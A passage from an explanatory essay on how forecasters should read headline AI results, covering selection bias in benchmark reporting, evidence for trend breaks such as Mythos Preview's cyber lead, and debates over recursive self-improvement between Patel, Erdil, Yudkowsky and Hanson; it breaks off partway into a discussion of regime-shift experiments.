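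This estimate is also uncertain, because Fable 5 may have lost points by refusing to answer. Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of TasteVal because it refused so many tasks. The 90% range for its score, 159 to 166, is also wide enough to include both estimates. A forecaster interested in the whole industry should have put Mythos Preview between two and six months ahead, with the lower half of that range more plausible if Fable 5's refusals were rare.

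### Seven months ahead on cyber tests

Anthropic made its strongest claims about computer security. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in that field, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, the largest lead in any of these comparisons. However, some people argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

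Part of the disagreement arose because two versions of the model shared the name Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a later, much stronger version in April, and the seven-month estimate is for that one.

The choice of tests also hid some of the difference. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on two widely used tests, Cybench and CyberGym. When two models are both near the top of a test, their scores can't show how far apart they are. The April version was clearly ahead on two harder tests that researchers released later, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A forecaster who looked only at the older tests would have concluded that the advance was small.

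Both of these tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding unknown flaws is mostly counts of flaws that companies reported. In April, 21 large organizations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find such flaws, and OpenAI had started a similar program. More searching would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

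The software library curl allows a rough adjustment for this, because its maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. One heavily checked program is a small sample, but it suggests that much of the large rise in reported flaws came from spending. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

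The seven-month lead therefore applies to attacks on known flaws, and forecasters should not extend it to security as a whole. It is also no better than the general scores for telling a change in the trend's slope from a one-time jump in level, because it is a single point above the trend line.

### What the later data showed

Results from the first few months favored a level jump. In May Anthropic (2026) reported that its next model, Opus 4.8, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was on the expected trendline.

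If Anthropic had been gaining 67 points a year, its best score would have risen by about 20 points between early April and late July. At 29 points a year it would have risen by more than 8, and at the old rate by 4. By mid-August its best public score was Fable 5's 162.5, no higher than most of the estimates for Mythos Preview. No other company had scored higher, and the line for all companies had reached 164.5. These scores rule out the ratio of 4.28 and count against 1.86, although they leave out any stronger models that companies had kept private.

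On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew partly on internal company data that the public scores left out. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

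This is close to the ratio of 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April, and the dates match too, since METR's comparison period ended a month before Opus 4.5. But the causes seem different. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and said AI had given no significant help. METR thinks most of the later speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

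How much Mythos Preview helped the people building its successors was a better clue in April. In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thought this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. It thought that doubling the speed of progress would require roughly ten times as much help. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain in productivity would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. METR's estimate is closer to Greenblatt's figure, though Anthropic had better models by October than in April.

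So the April score did not predict the doubling, even though one of the slope ratios turned out to be about right. In the worked example of Bayes' rule, the forecaster began with a 7% probability of a level jump and a 3% probability of a doubled slope. A result that fits both equally well doesn't change their ratio, so if Mythos Preview was a real change, there was a 30% chance that the slope had doubled. The forecaster had reason to lower that estimate because of Opus 4.7's ordinary score and to raise it because of the staff poll.

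The whole industry has sped up much less than Anthropic, at least on METR's other measure, time horizons. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is only about 10% shorter than the four months METR had seen in 2024. TasteVal's compute multiplier suggests a larger change, but the break in its trend came with an OpenAI model, four months before Mythos Preview. By November, a forecaster had good reason to use a faster rate to predict when Anthropic would reach a milestone, but much less reason to use one to predict when the first company would reach it.

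## How selection inflates headline results

The tests for a change of slope assume that each score is a fair measurement of its model. Headline scores usually aren't, because people select them. A developer decides which tests to give the model, how much computing power to spend on each answer and which scores to publish, and journalists then report the most striking ones. Few people hear about the tests on which the model did no better than expected.

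### The best of twenty tests

Suppose a new model is exactly on trend and its developer runs twenty tests. Noise in each score makes the model look early or late, with a standard deviation of three months. The model's average lead across the tests will be close to zero. But the highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best test will make the model look about 5.6 months ahead of trend.

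With five tests the figure is 3.5 months, and with a hundred it is 7.5. If five companies run twenty tests each and newspapers cover only the best result, readers are seeing the best of a hundred. (Real tests overlap, so twenty of them give luck fewer than twenty independent chances.)

If somebody repeated the model's best test with fresh questions, its score would on average return to the trend. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme score is usually partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

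Developers can also choose which field to emphasize. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gave a mathematics score of 98% in the first paragraph of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts the model at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index overall, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the four-point gap between Astra's mathematics and overall scores on the index equals about three and a half months of progress. Astra may be that good at mathematics, but a forecaster who treated its mathematics score on the index as a measure of general ability would overestimate general progress by that amount.

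### How far to shrink a surprising score

A forecaster can correct for luck by shrinking the observed lead toward the trend:

expected true lead = observed lead × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance describes how much models' true leads usually differ from zero, and the noise variance describes how much luck moves a score. Suppose true leads have a standard deviation of two months and noise has a standard deviation of three months. The variances are then 4 and 9, so the forecaster should keep 4/13, or 31%, of any measured lead. A six-month lead on one test becomes an estimated lead of 1.8 months.

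This calculation applies to a test the forecaster chose before seeing the score. If the six months came from the best of twenty tests, the forecaster should subtract the 5.6 months that luck alone would produce, then shrink the remaining 0.4. If six months was the average of all twenty, most of the noise has already canceled out.

| Where the six-month lead came from | Expected true lead |
|---|---|
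| Average of twenty tests | 5.4 months |
| One test chosen in advance | 1.8 months |
| Best of twenty tests | About a week |

(The table assumes that the model's true lead is the same on every test.)

The formula also assumes that true leads follow a bell curve, which makes large jumps practically impossible. It would cut a 30-month lead to nine months, although noise of this size would almost never produce a 30-month lead. For a lead that large, the forecaster should use Bayes' rule directly and give real jumps and outright errors their own probabilities. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* similarly advises that large gaps between models' scores are informative, but that selective reporting and differences in method often outweigh small ones.

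Some headline results are outright errors. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on a test of fixing real software bugs. The result attracted a lot of attention in the first few days, but the test files had accidentally included each program's later history, and the model had looked up the fixes there.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25% of them. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported the discrepancy in *OpenAI's o3*.

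Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. It may have let the model compute for longer. And OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had announced.

The new problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had failed every new problem, it would still have scored about 16%.

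OpenAI's December announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, as Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's main developer, pointed out in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The higher score became the headline, though Epoch AI did not know exactly what produced it. The lower score would have been a good forecast of the released model's score. A smaller model, o3-mini, also scored higher in OpenAI's test (32%) than in Epoch AI's (11%).

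A former Olympiad silver medalist wrote that post. He had been "really freaked out" by the 25%, but concluded a few months later that he and Glazer had both updated too far.

The 25% score for o3 did turn out to be a good preview of public models about a year later. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test, although Epoch AI had by then raised the limit on how much text a model could produce.

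FrontierMath now has little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest section, apparently missing only one of the 41 private problems.

### The same model at $26 and $4,560 a task

OpenAI's December announcement also included scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 at two levels of spending. The preview's figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the released model's come from its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

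| Model | Attempts per task | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, medium effort | Not given | Not given | 53% |
| Released o3, low effort | Not given | Not given | 41% |

ARC Prize has revised the cost estimates more than once. The expensive run used about 172 times as much computing power, and each of those 7.4 doublings added an average of only 1.6 points. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

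Even the cheaper preview run beat the released model by more than twenty points. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC Prize's public practice puzzles, and said it had not trained the released version on them directly. It also gave the released model less computing power. Every version of o3 was a large advance on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that had scored 5%, but the size of the advance depended heavily on these conditions.

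Selection nearly produced another misleading score in ARC Prize's own tests. At high effort, the released o3 finished only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The tasks it finished early tended to be easier. If the unfinished tasks count as failures, its score was about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize has since introduced two harder versions of ARC-AGI. The released version of o3 scored less than 3% on the first, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams have now passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and the best reached 91.25%.

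Scores still differ between test conditions. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the set of tools around the model. Both scores are correct. ARC Prize also obtained 99.9% when it gave Astra a more powerful harness, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026).

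Forlini also quotes a disclaimer from the announcement: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Taking a maximum introduces the same bias as picking the best test. If a model is equally good at five effort settings and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

A model's lead over a rival can change by more than that. Over two days, OpenAI's page listed Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 as 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. These correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. Astra's score stayed the same, so its lead went from four problems to eight and then to six.

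### Developers' scores against independent ones

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) measured how much developers overstate their models' scores. It compared developers' scores with independent evaluators' scores for the same model on the same test, using 194 such pairs. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval: 3.5 to 6.6). The overstatement did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

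The estimate relies on only 15 tests that had enough paired scores, and language models did much of the matching. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* reports that an audit found 27 problems with the method, and it presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical. That is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 5.0 points unless a minority of very large gaps account for most of it.

Epoch AI found much less exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. It compared its own results with the published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers. The published scores were higher by an average of only 0.7 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. That average has a margin of error of about two points, so an average overstatement of five points is very unlikely on this test.

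These findings can both be right. A multiple-choice test gives developers relatively little to adjust. Epoch AI still got scores ranging from 74% to 80% from one model by varying the prompt and the randomness of its answers, though that spread could have been chance. On FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3, developers can also vary the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing.

Published results usually have no independent score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had a score from only one party. Of 181 sets of scores from more than one organization, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly available models and found that only eight included any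 third-party evaluation, while 22 copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports.

A forecaster shouldn't automatically subtract five points from each new developer score. If the earlier scores on the trend also came from developers and were inflated by the same amount, the whole line is five points too high and the new model's lead is unaffected. The correction matters when the sources are mixed, or when developers have begun spending much more per answer.

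### Results that are hard to inflate

A computer-checked proof is correct no matter how much its makers spent or how often they failed first. A public match announced in advance is also hard to inflate. News outlets reported Deep Blue's defeat in 1996, and they would have reported a loss by AlphaGo to Lee Sedol. But DeepMind could have kept quiet about a defeat in its private match against Fan Hui, and OpenAI could have done the same about a failure at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it had not officially entered.

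Selection can still mislead people about how often a system succeeds. Suppose a company tries 500 open problems and has a 1% chance of solving each. It has a 99% chance of solving at least one, and could announce a genuine proof without mentioning the other attempts. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that prevents this. It has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget, and failures count too.

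Secrecy, by contrast, makes the public record understate what laboratories can do. OpenAI had o3 at least four months before the public could use it, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic relied on internal data. A forecaster who uses public results to predict when a laboratory will first build something should therefore subtract the usual delay before publication from the predicted date.

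A change in how long a company waits to announce its models changes how far a new result is above trend. If a company usually waits six months to announce a model and then announces one after two, that model will look four months ahead of trend even if progress was steady. A constant delay doesn't have this effect, because it shifts every point on the chart equally.

### How far to discount

The most useful check is an independent score for the released model, measured under the same conditions as the earlier points on the trend. If one exists, the forecaster should use it instead of the developer's score. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that means using 62.7%, unless the forecaster wants to know what the model can do with the best available tools.

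Without an independent score, the size of the discount should depend on how much freedom the developer had. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, a discount of about a point is probably enough. On tests that allowed tools and large budgets, o3 and o3-mini lost around three-fifths and two-thirds of their scores, respectively, when Epoch AI tested them. These two cases were selected because they are notorious, but they are still a reason to keep a wide range until somebody repeats the test.

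Forecasters should also look for the cost per task and compare results at similar costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* makes this easier by showing only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

Finally, the forecaster needs to estimate how many tests the developer ran, since developers rarely disclose this. A rough guess is enough because, with noise of three months, going from twenty tests to a hundred adds only about two months to the lead that luck alone would produce.

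## What a feat in one field says about AI in general

Forecasters don't need to discount a computer-checked proof for selective reporting, but it may still be weak evidence of what AI can do beyond proofs. A headline result calls for two separate updates. The update on the skill the AI demonstrated is often large. The size of the update on a broader target, such as AI that can do any expert's work, depends on how strongly the skill and the target are linked.

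Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI will achieve some famous feat this year, and a 20% chance that AI will be able to do any expert's work by 2035. If an AI then achieves the feat, the first probability rises to 100%. How much the second should change depends on how much more likely the feat was if AI will be able to do any expert's work by 2035 than if it won't.

| Link | Chance of the feat if the target arrives by 2035 | Chance of the feat if it doesn't | Chance of the target after the feat |
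|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Weak | 12% | 9.5% | 24% |
| Strong | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The feat was equally surprising in every row. When the link is weak, the forecaster goes from doubting the feat would happen to being certain that it did, yet the broad forecast rises by only four points.

People tend to overestimate how well an AI's skill in one field predicts its skill in others, because skills go together in humans. A person who can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can also read a clock. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 but still couldn't reliably tell the time, according to the Stanford report quoted in VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Morris, Altman and colleagues call models *jagged* when they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple (*Characterizing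 Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026).

### Judging the link, and the case of chess

The method behind a feat is usually better evidence about AI in general than the feat itself. A method that uses nothing specific to the task may work on other tasks too. The feat is weaker evidence the more people tailored the system to the task, for example with hand-written rules or special chips. The best evidence is the same system succeeding at something else, preferably something its makers had not prepared it for.

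For decades, many people thought chess was strongly linked to general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent.

Deep Blue could only play chess, the game IBM designed it for. Its basic method of searching ahead works for other board games, but programmers had known that method since the 1950s, and it was little use in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging which Go player was ahead. AlphaGo had to learn to judge this from examples.

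Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov was roughly on trend for computer chess, so forecasters who had followed that trend should have changed their views on chess programs only slightly. The update about AI in general should have been close to zero. If anything, forecasters who had treated chess as a milestone on the way to general AI learned that it wasn't one. They could have worked this out before 1997, because Deep Blue's builders had published descriptions of its design.

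### The AlphaGo Zero dispute

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, was a harder case because its method looked much more general. It revived an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase" in ability, in which one project's AI would improve itself until, within weeks or hours, it far surpassed everything else. Hanson expected many companies to improve together by sharing methods and knowledge.

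In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had one neural network where earlier versions had two, and it used no human games or hand-made features. Within three days it was stronger than any human, without using the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that the need for such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains, and that a single laboratory would not get far ahead because it would need parts from many other companies.

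Yudkowsky also emphasized speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without an AI that improved itself. This was his weakest point, because AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of a steady trend in programs' results in handicap games. The four specialized chips he mentioned were enough for the finished program to play, but training it took vastly more computation.

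Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was a welcome addition. But because most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, he thought one more tool was little evidence that the set was nearly complete, which in effect put the likelihood ratio close to 1.

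Later programs showed that the method worked beyond Go, which one Go program could not have shown. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used nearly the same method to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat the leading program in each. In 2019 MuZero learned all three, and dozens of Atari games, without being told the rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and every game offered a clear score and almost unlimited practice.

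Broad ability came instead from language models, which partly support each side. One fairly simple design, the transformer, now handles text, images and speech, which counts against Hanson's view that broad systems would need complicated combinations of tools. Hanson could reply that today's AI agents rely on a lot of other software. But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could not do without human knowledge as AlphaGo Zero had.

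*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* graded the predictions from the original debate and put Hanson slightly ahead. AI designs became more alike, as he had expected, and an improvement to one system usually helped others. Progress also depended much more on computing power than Yudkowsky had thought. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts. Hanson had considered it promising, but the grader calls it the wrong approach.

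Hanson did worse on speed. In 2012 he extrapolated from AI experts' estimates of past progress and put human-level AI a century or more away (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). Few forecasters would defend that date now. Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the others behind, which also hasn't happened so far. Other Go programs caught up with professionals about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the leading AI companies of 2026 are usually months apart.

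AlphaGo Zero was decent evidence that a simple design can replace knowledge built in by hand wherever an AI can practice without limit. But it was poor evidence about whether one laboratory would gain a large lead over the others, because rivals working on a board game have little to share.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science within four months.

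| Month (2026) | What AI proved | Company |
|---|---|---|
| August | At least 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where it puts them | Anthropic |
| September | The equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force | OpenAI |
| October | The Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| October | The local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |

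The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies two other central conjectures. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof a day after its release.

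These results are much more closely linked to other abilities than Deep Blue's victory was, because the systems were language models working as agents, using the same basic technology that writes software and answers questions. The amount of tailoring varied. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the August result began when an employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. The September proof took about ten thousand agents 88 hours. OpenAI said that the same model had also solved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics.

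Gusev and Bernal Neira tested whether this kind of success extends beyond mathematics. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making real progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science, including thermodynamics and catalysis. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months.

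The experiment is good evidence that the link extends at least partly to other theoretical sciences. It is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check by proof or computation, because the agents were told to use those checks wherever they could. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which no one has yet run.

### Patel's argument for 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a much broader conclusion from AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In mid-November, a week before the Riemann proof, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

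The argument is that success in mathematics suggests AI will soon be excellent at AI research, and that such AI would then quickly build AI that is good at everything else. Patel does not claim that proving theorems directly makes a model good at other jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't work as his video editor.

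The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only a means to it. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe produces a better model, and they will use one that nobody understands. An AI that persistently tries combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

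His example is the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but others had already identified its main ingredient, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. In mathematics, current models find this kind of connection between existing ideas.

Cindy Wu, a critic on the social network X, objected that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague goal such as "be more helpful" into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that improvements often spread beyond the tasks they were developed on.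 Researchers developed the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

The spread of reasoning models is the stronger part of this answer because, in their case, training on checkable problems also helped in other areas. The first measure on Patel's list has a weakness that became clear with GPT-3. Even great skill at improving text prediction would not automatically let an AI identify which abilities it was gaining.

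Experiments are also slower to check than proofs. A computer can check most proofs in hours, but researchers have to train a model to test a training recipe, and a recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Patel also cites direct evidence about AI research, which does not depend on a comparison with mathematics. He points to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and to the company's own report that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters who have measurements like these should rely on them more than on theorems, because another proof adds little to the first step once they know how well AI does AI research.

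### Erdil's argument for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil says he and Patel disagree mainly about Patel's second step. For progress to explode, AI researchers would have to make better and better use of fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, over many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to make it likely.

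Two people can learn the same thing from AI's results in mathematics and still disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2026 results raise from 30% to 70% the chance that AI will soon match the best AI researchers, and that an intelligence explosion can't happen unless it does.

| Chance that such AI leads to an explosion before 2029 | Chance of an explosion before the results | After |
|---|---|---|
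| 25% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 52.5% |

The forecasters in both rows make the same large update on AI research. One still finishes close to Erdil's figure and the other close to Kokotajlo's, because they disagreed beforehand about the feedback loop, and proving a theorem gives no evidence about that loop. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is somewhat better evidence, but the company was also adding computing power, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if its computing power were fixed.

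Erdil also had less reason than most people to be surprised by AI's success in mathematics. His 2025 essay argues that AI's present abilities are a poor guide to which tasks it will learn next. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil therefore recommends asking how hard a task is in itself. AI should first match people at tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given humans very efficient methods. On this basis, he expected AI to match people early at scientific reasoning and later at perception and movement.

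The essay estimated the chance of human-level AI without using any particular feat. The missing ingredient, Erdil reasoned, is a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations' worth of search. If developers had already used up to 10^30, there were 15 orders of magnitude left, and he assumed that the answer was equally likely to be in any of them. He expected total computation to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15:

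chance of success by 2030 = 3 / 15 = 20%

Erdil halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. The even spread across 15 orders of magnitude is close to a guess, so the figure is best read as a reason not to put the chance near zero.

Part of the ten-year gap between Patel's date and Erdil's arises because Patel is forecasting AI that matches the best experts, while Erdil is forecasting full automation, which requires more than intelligence. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that no laboratory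 milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Does success carry over to work that is hard to check?

Patel's first step is easier to test than his second, because AI companies now record how often their agents finish real research tasks. OpenAI published such estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures here come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

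| Research tasks handed to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human help. By October, agents were succeeding more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

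These rates are much lower than the scores on tests with checkable answers, where METR found that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. By a rough calculation that assumes success falls steadily each time the length of a task doubles, OpenAI's agents completed half of the research tasks lasting a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That length would have doubled about every five months. At that rate, performance on research tasks would be about a year and a half behind performance on METR's tests, or about a year behind at METR's faster rate.

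The calculation relies on two figures for each month, and METR and OpenAI chose their tasks and judged success differently. Even so, success on checkable tests seems to carry over partly to research tasks. There should be no large gap if it carried over fully, and success on research tasks should not have roughly doubled in seven months if it didn't carry over at all.

OpenAI also estimated that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The code is arguably easier to check than the monitoring, since engineers can run it and measure its speed, so a checkable result does not guarantee that agents will do well. The difficulty of the task and how much an agent has to know about the company's other software may matter as much as whether the result can be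 checked.

The work that is hardest to check barely appears in these figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents more complex tasks over the first eight months of 2026, but that high-level planning remained rare. Choosing a research direction, for example, is hard to check because it can take months to learn whether the choice was right. Agents could reach 90% on every task in OpenAI's table without showing that they can make such choices well.

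Patel can reply that AI research may not need many of them if agents can try thousands of directions and keep what works. That depends on how much computing power each attempt takes, which is also the basis of Erdil's doubt about the feedback loop. A forecaster could learn more about this from a year of records showing how much agents improve training methods with a fixed amount of computing power than from another famous proof.

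## How forecasters have reacted to headline results

Forecasters don't always give the most weight to the most informative evidence. In experiments, people often change their minds too much after a striking but weak result and too little after a dull but strong one. AI forecasters may have made both mistakes, though most have underestimated progress over the past two years.

### What experiments predict

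In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky told participants that a spinning coin would land on its favored side three times in five, but not which side that was. The participants then saw a count of heads and tails and judged how likely it was that the coin favored heads.

Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Five more heads than tails give odds of 1.5^5, or 7.6 to 1, however many spins there were.

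| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

In Griffin and Tversky's coin-spinning study, participants reacted mainly to how lopsided the counts of heads and tails were, which the paper called the *strength* of the evidence. They paid too little attention to its *weight*, the number of spins. If forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a vivid AI result that rests on little data, such as Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov, and underreact to modest gains measured over thousands of games, like those on the Swedish rating list.

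In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu studied a problem closer to detecting a slope change. Participants watched ten draws, starting from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to a mostly blue bin. Participants knew this chance, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the share of each bin's main color, which ranged from 60% to 90%. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

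The table gives the correct answers, by Bayes' rule, for the two extreme conditions when the first balls are all blue.

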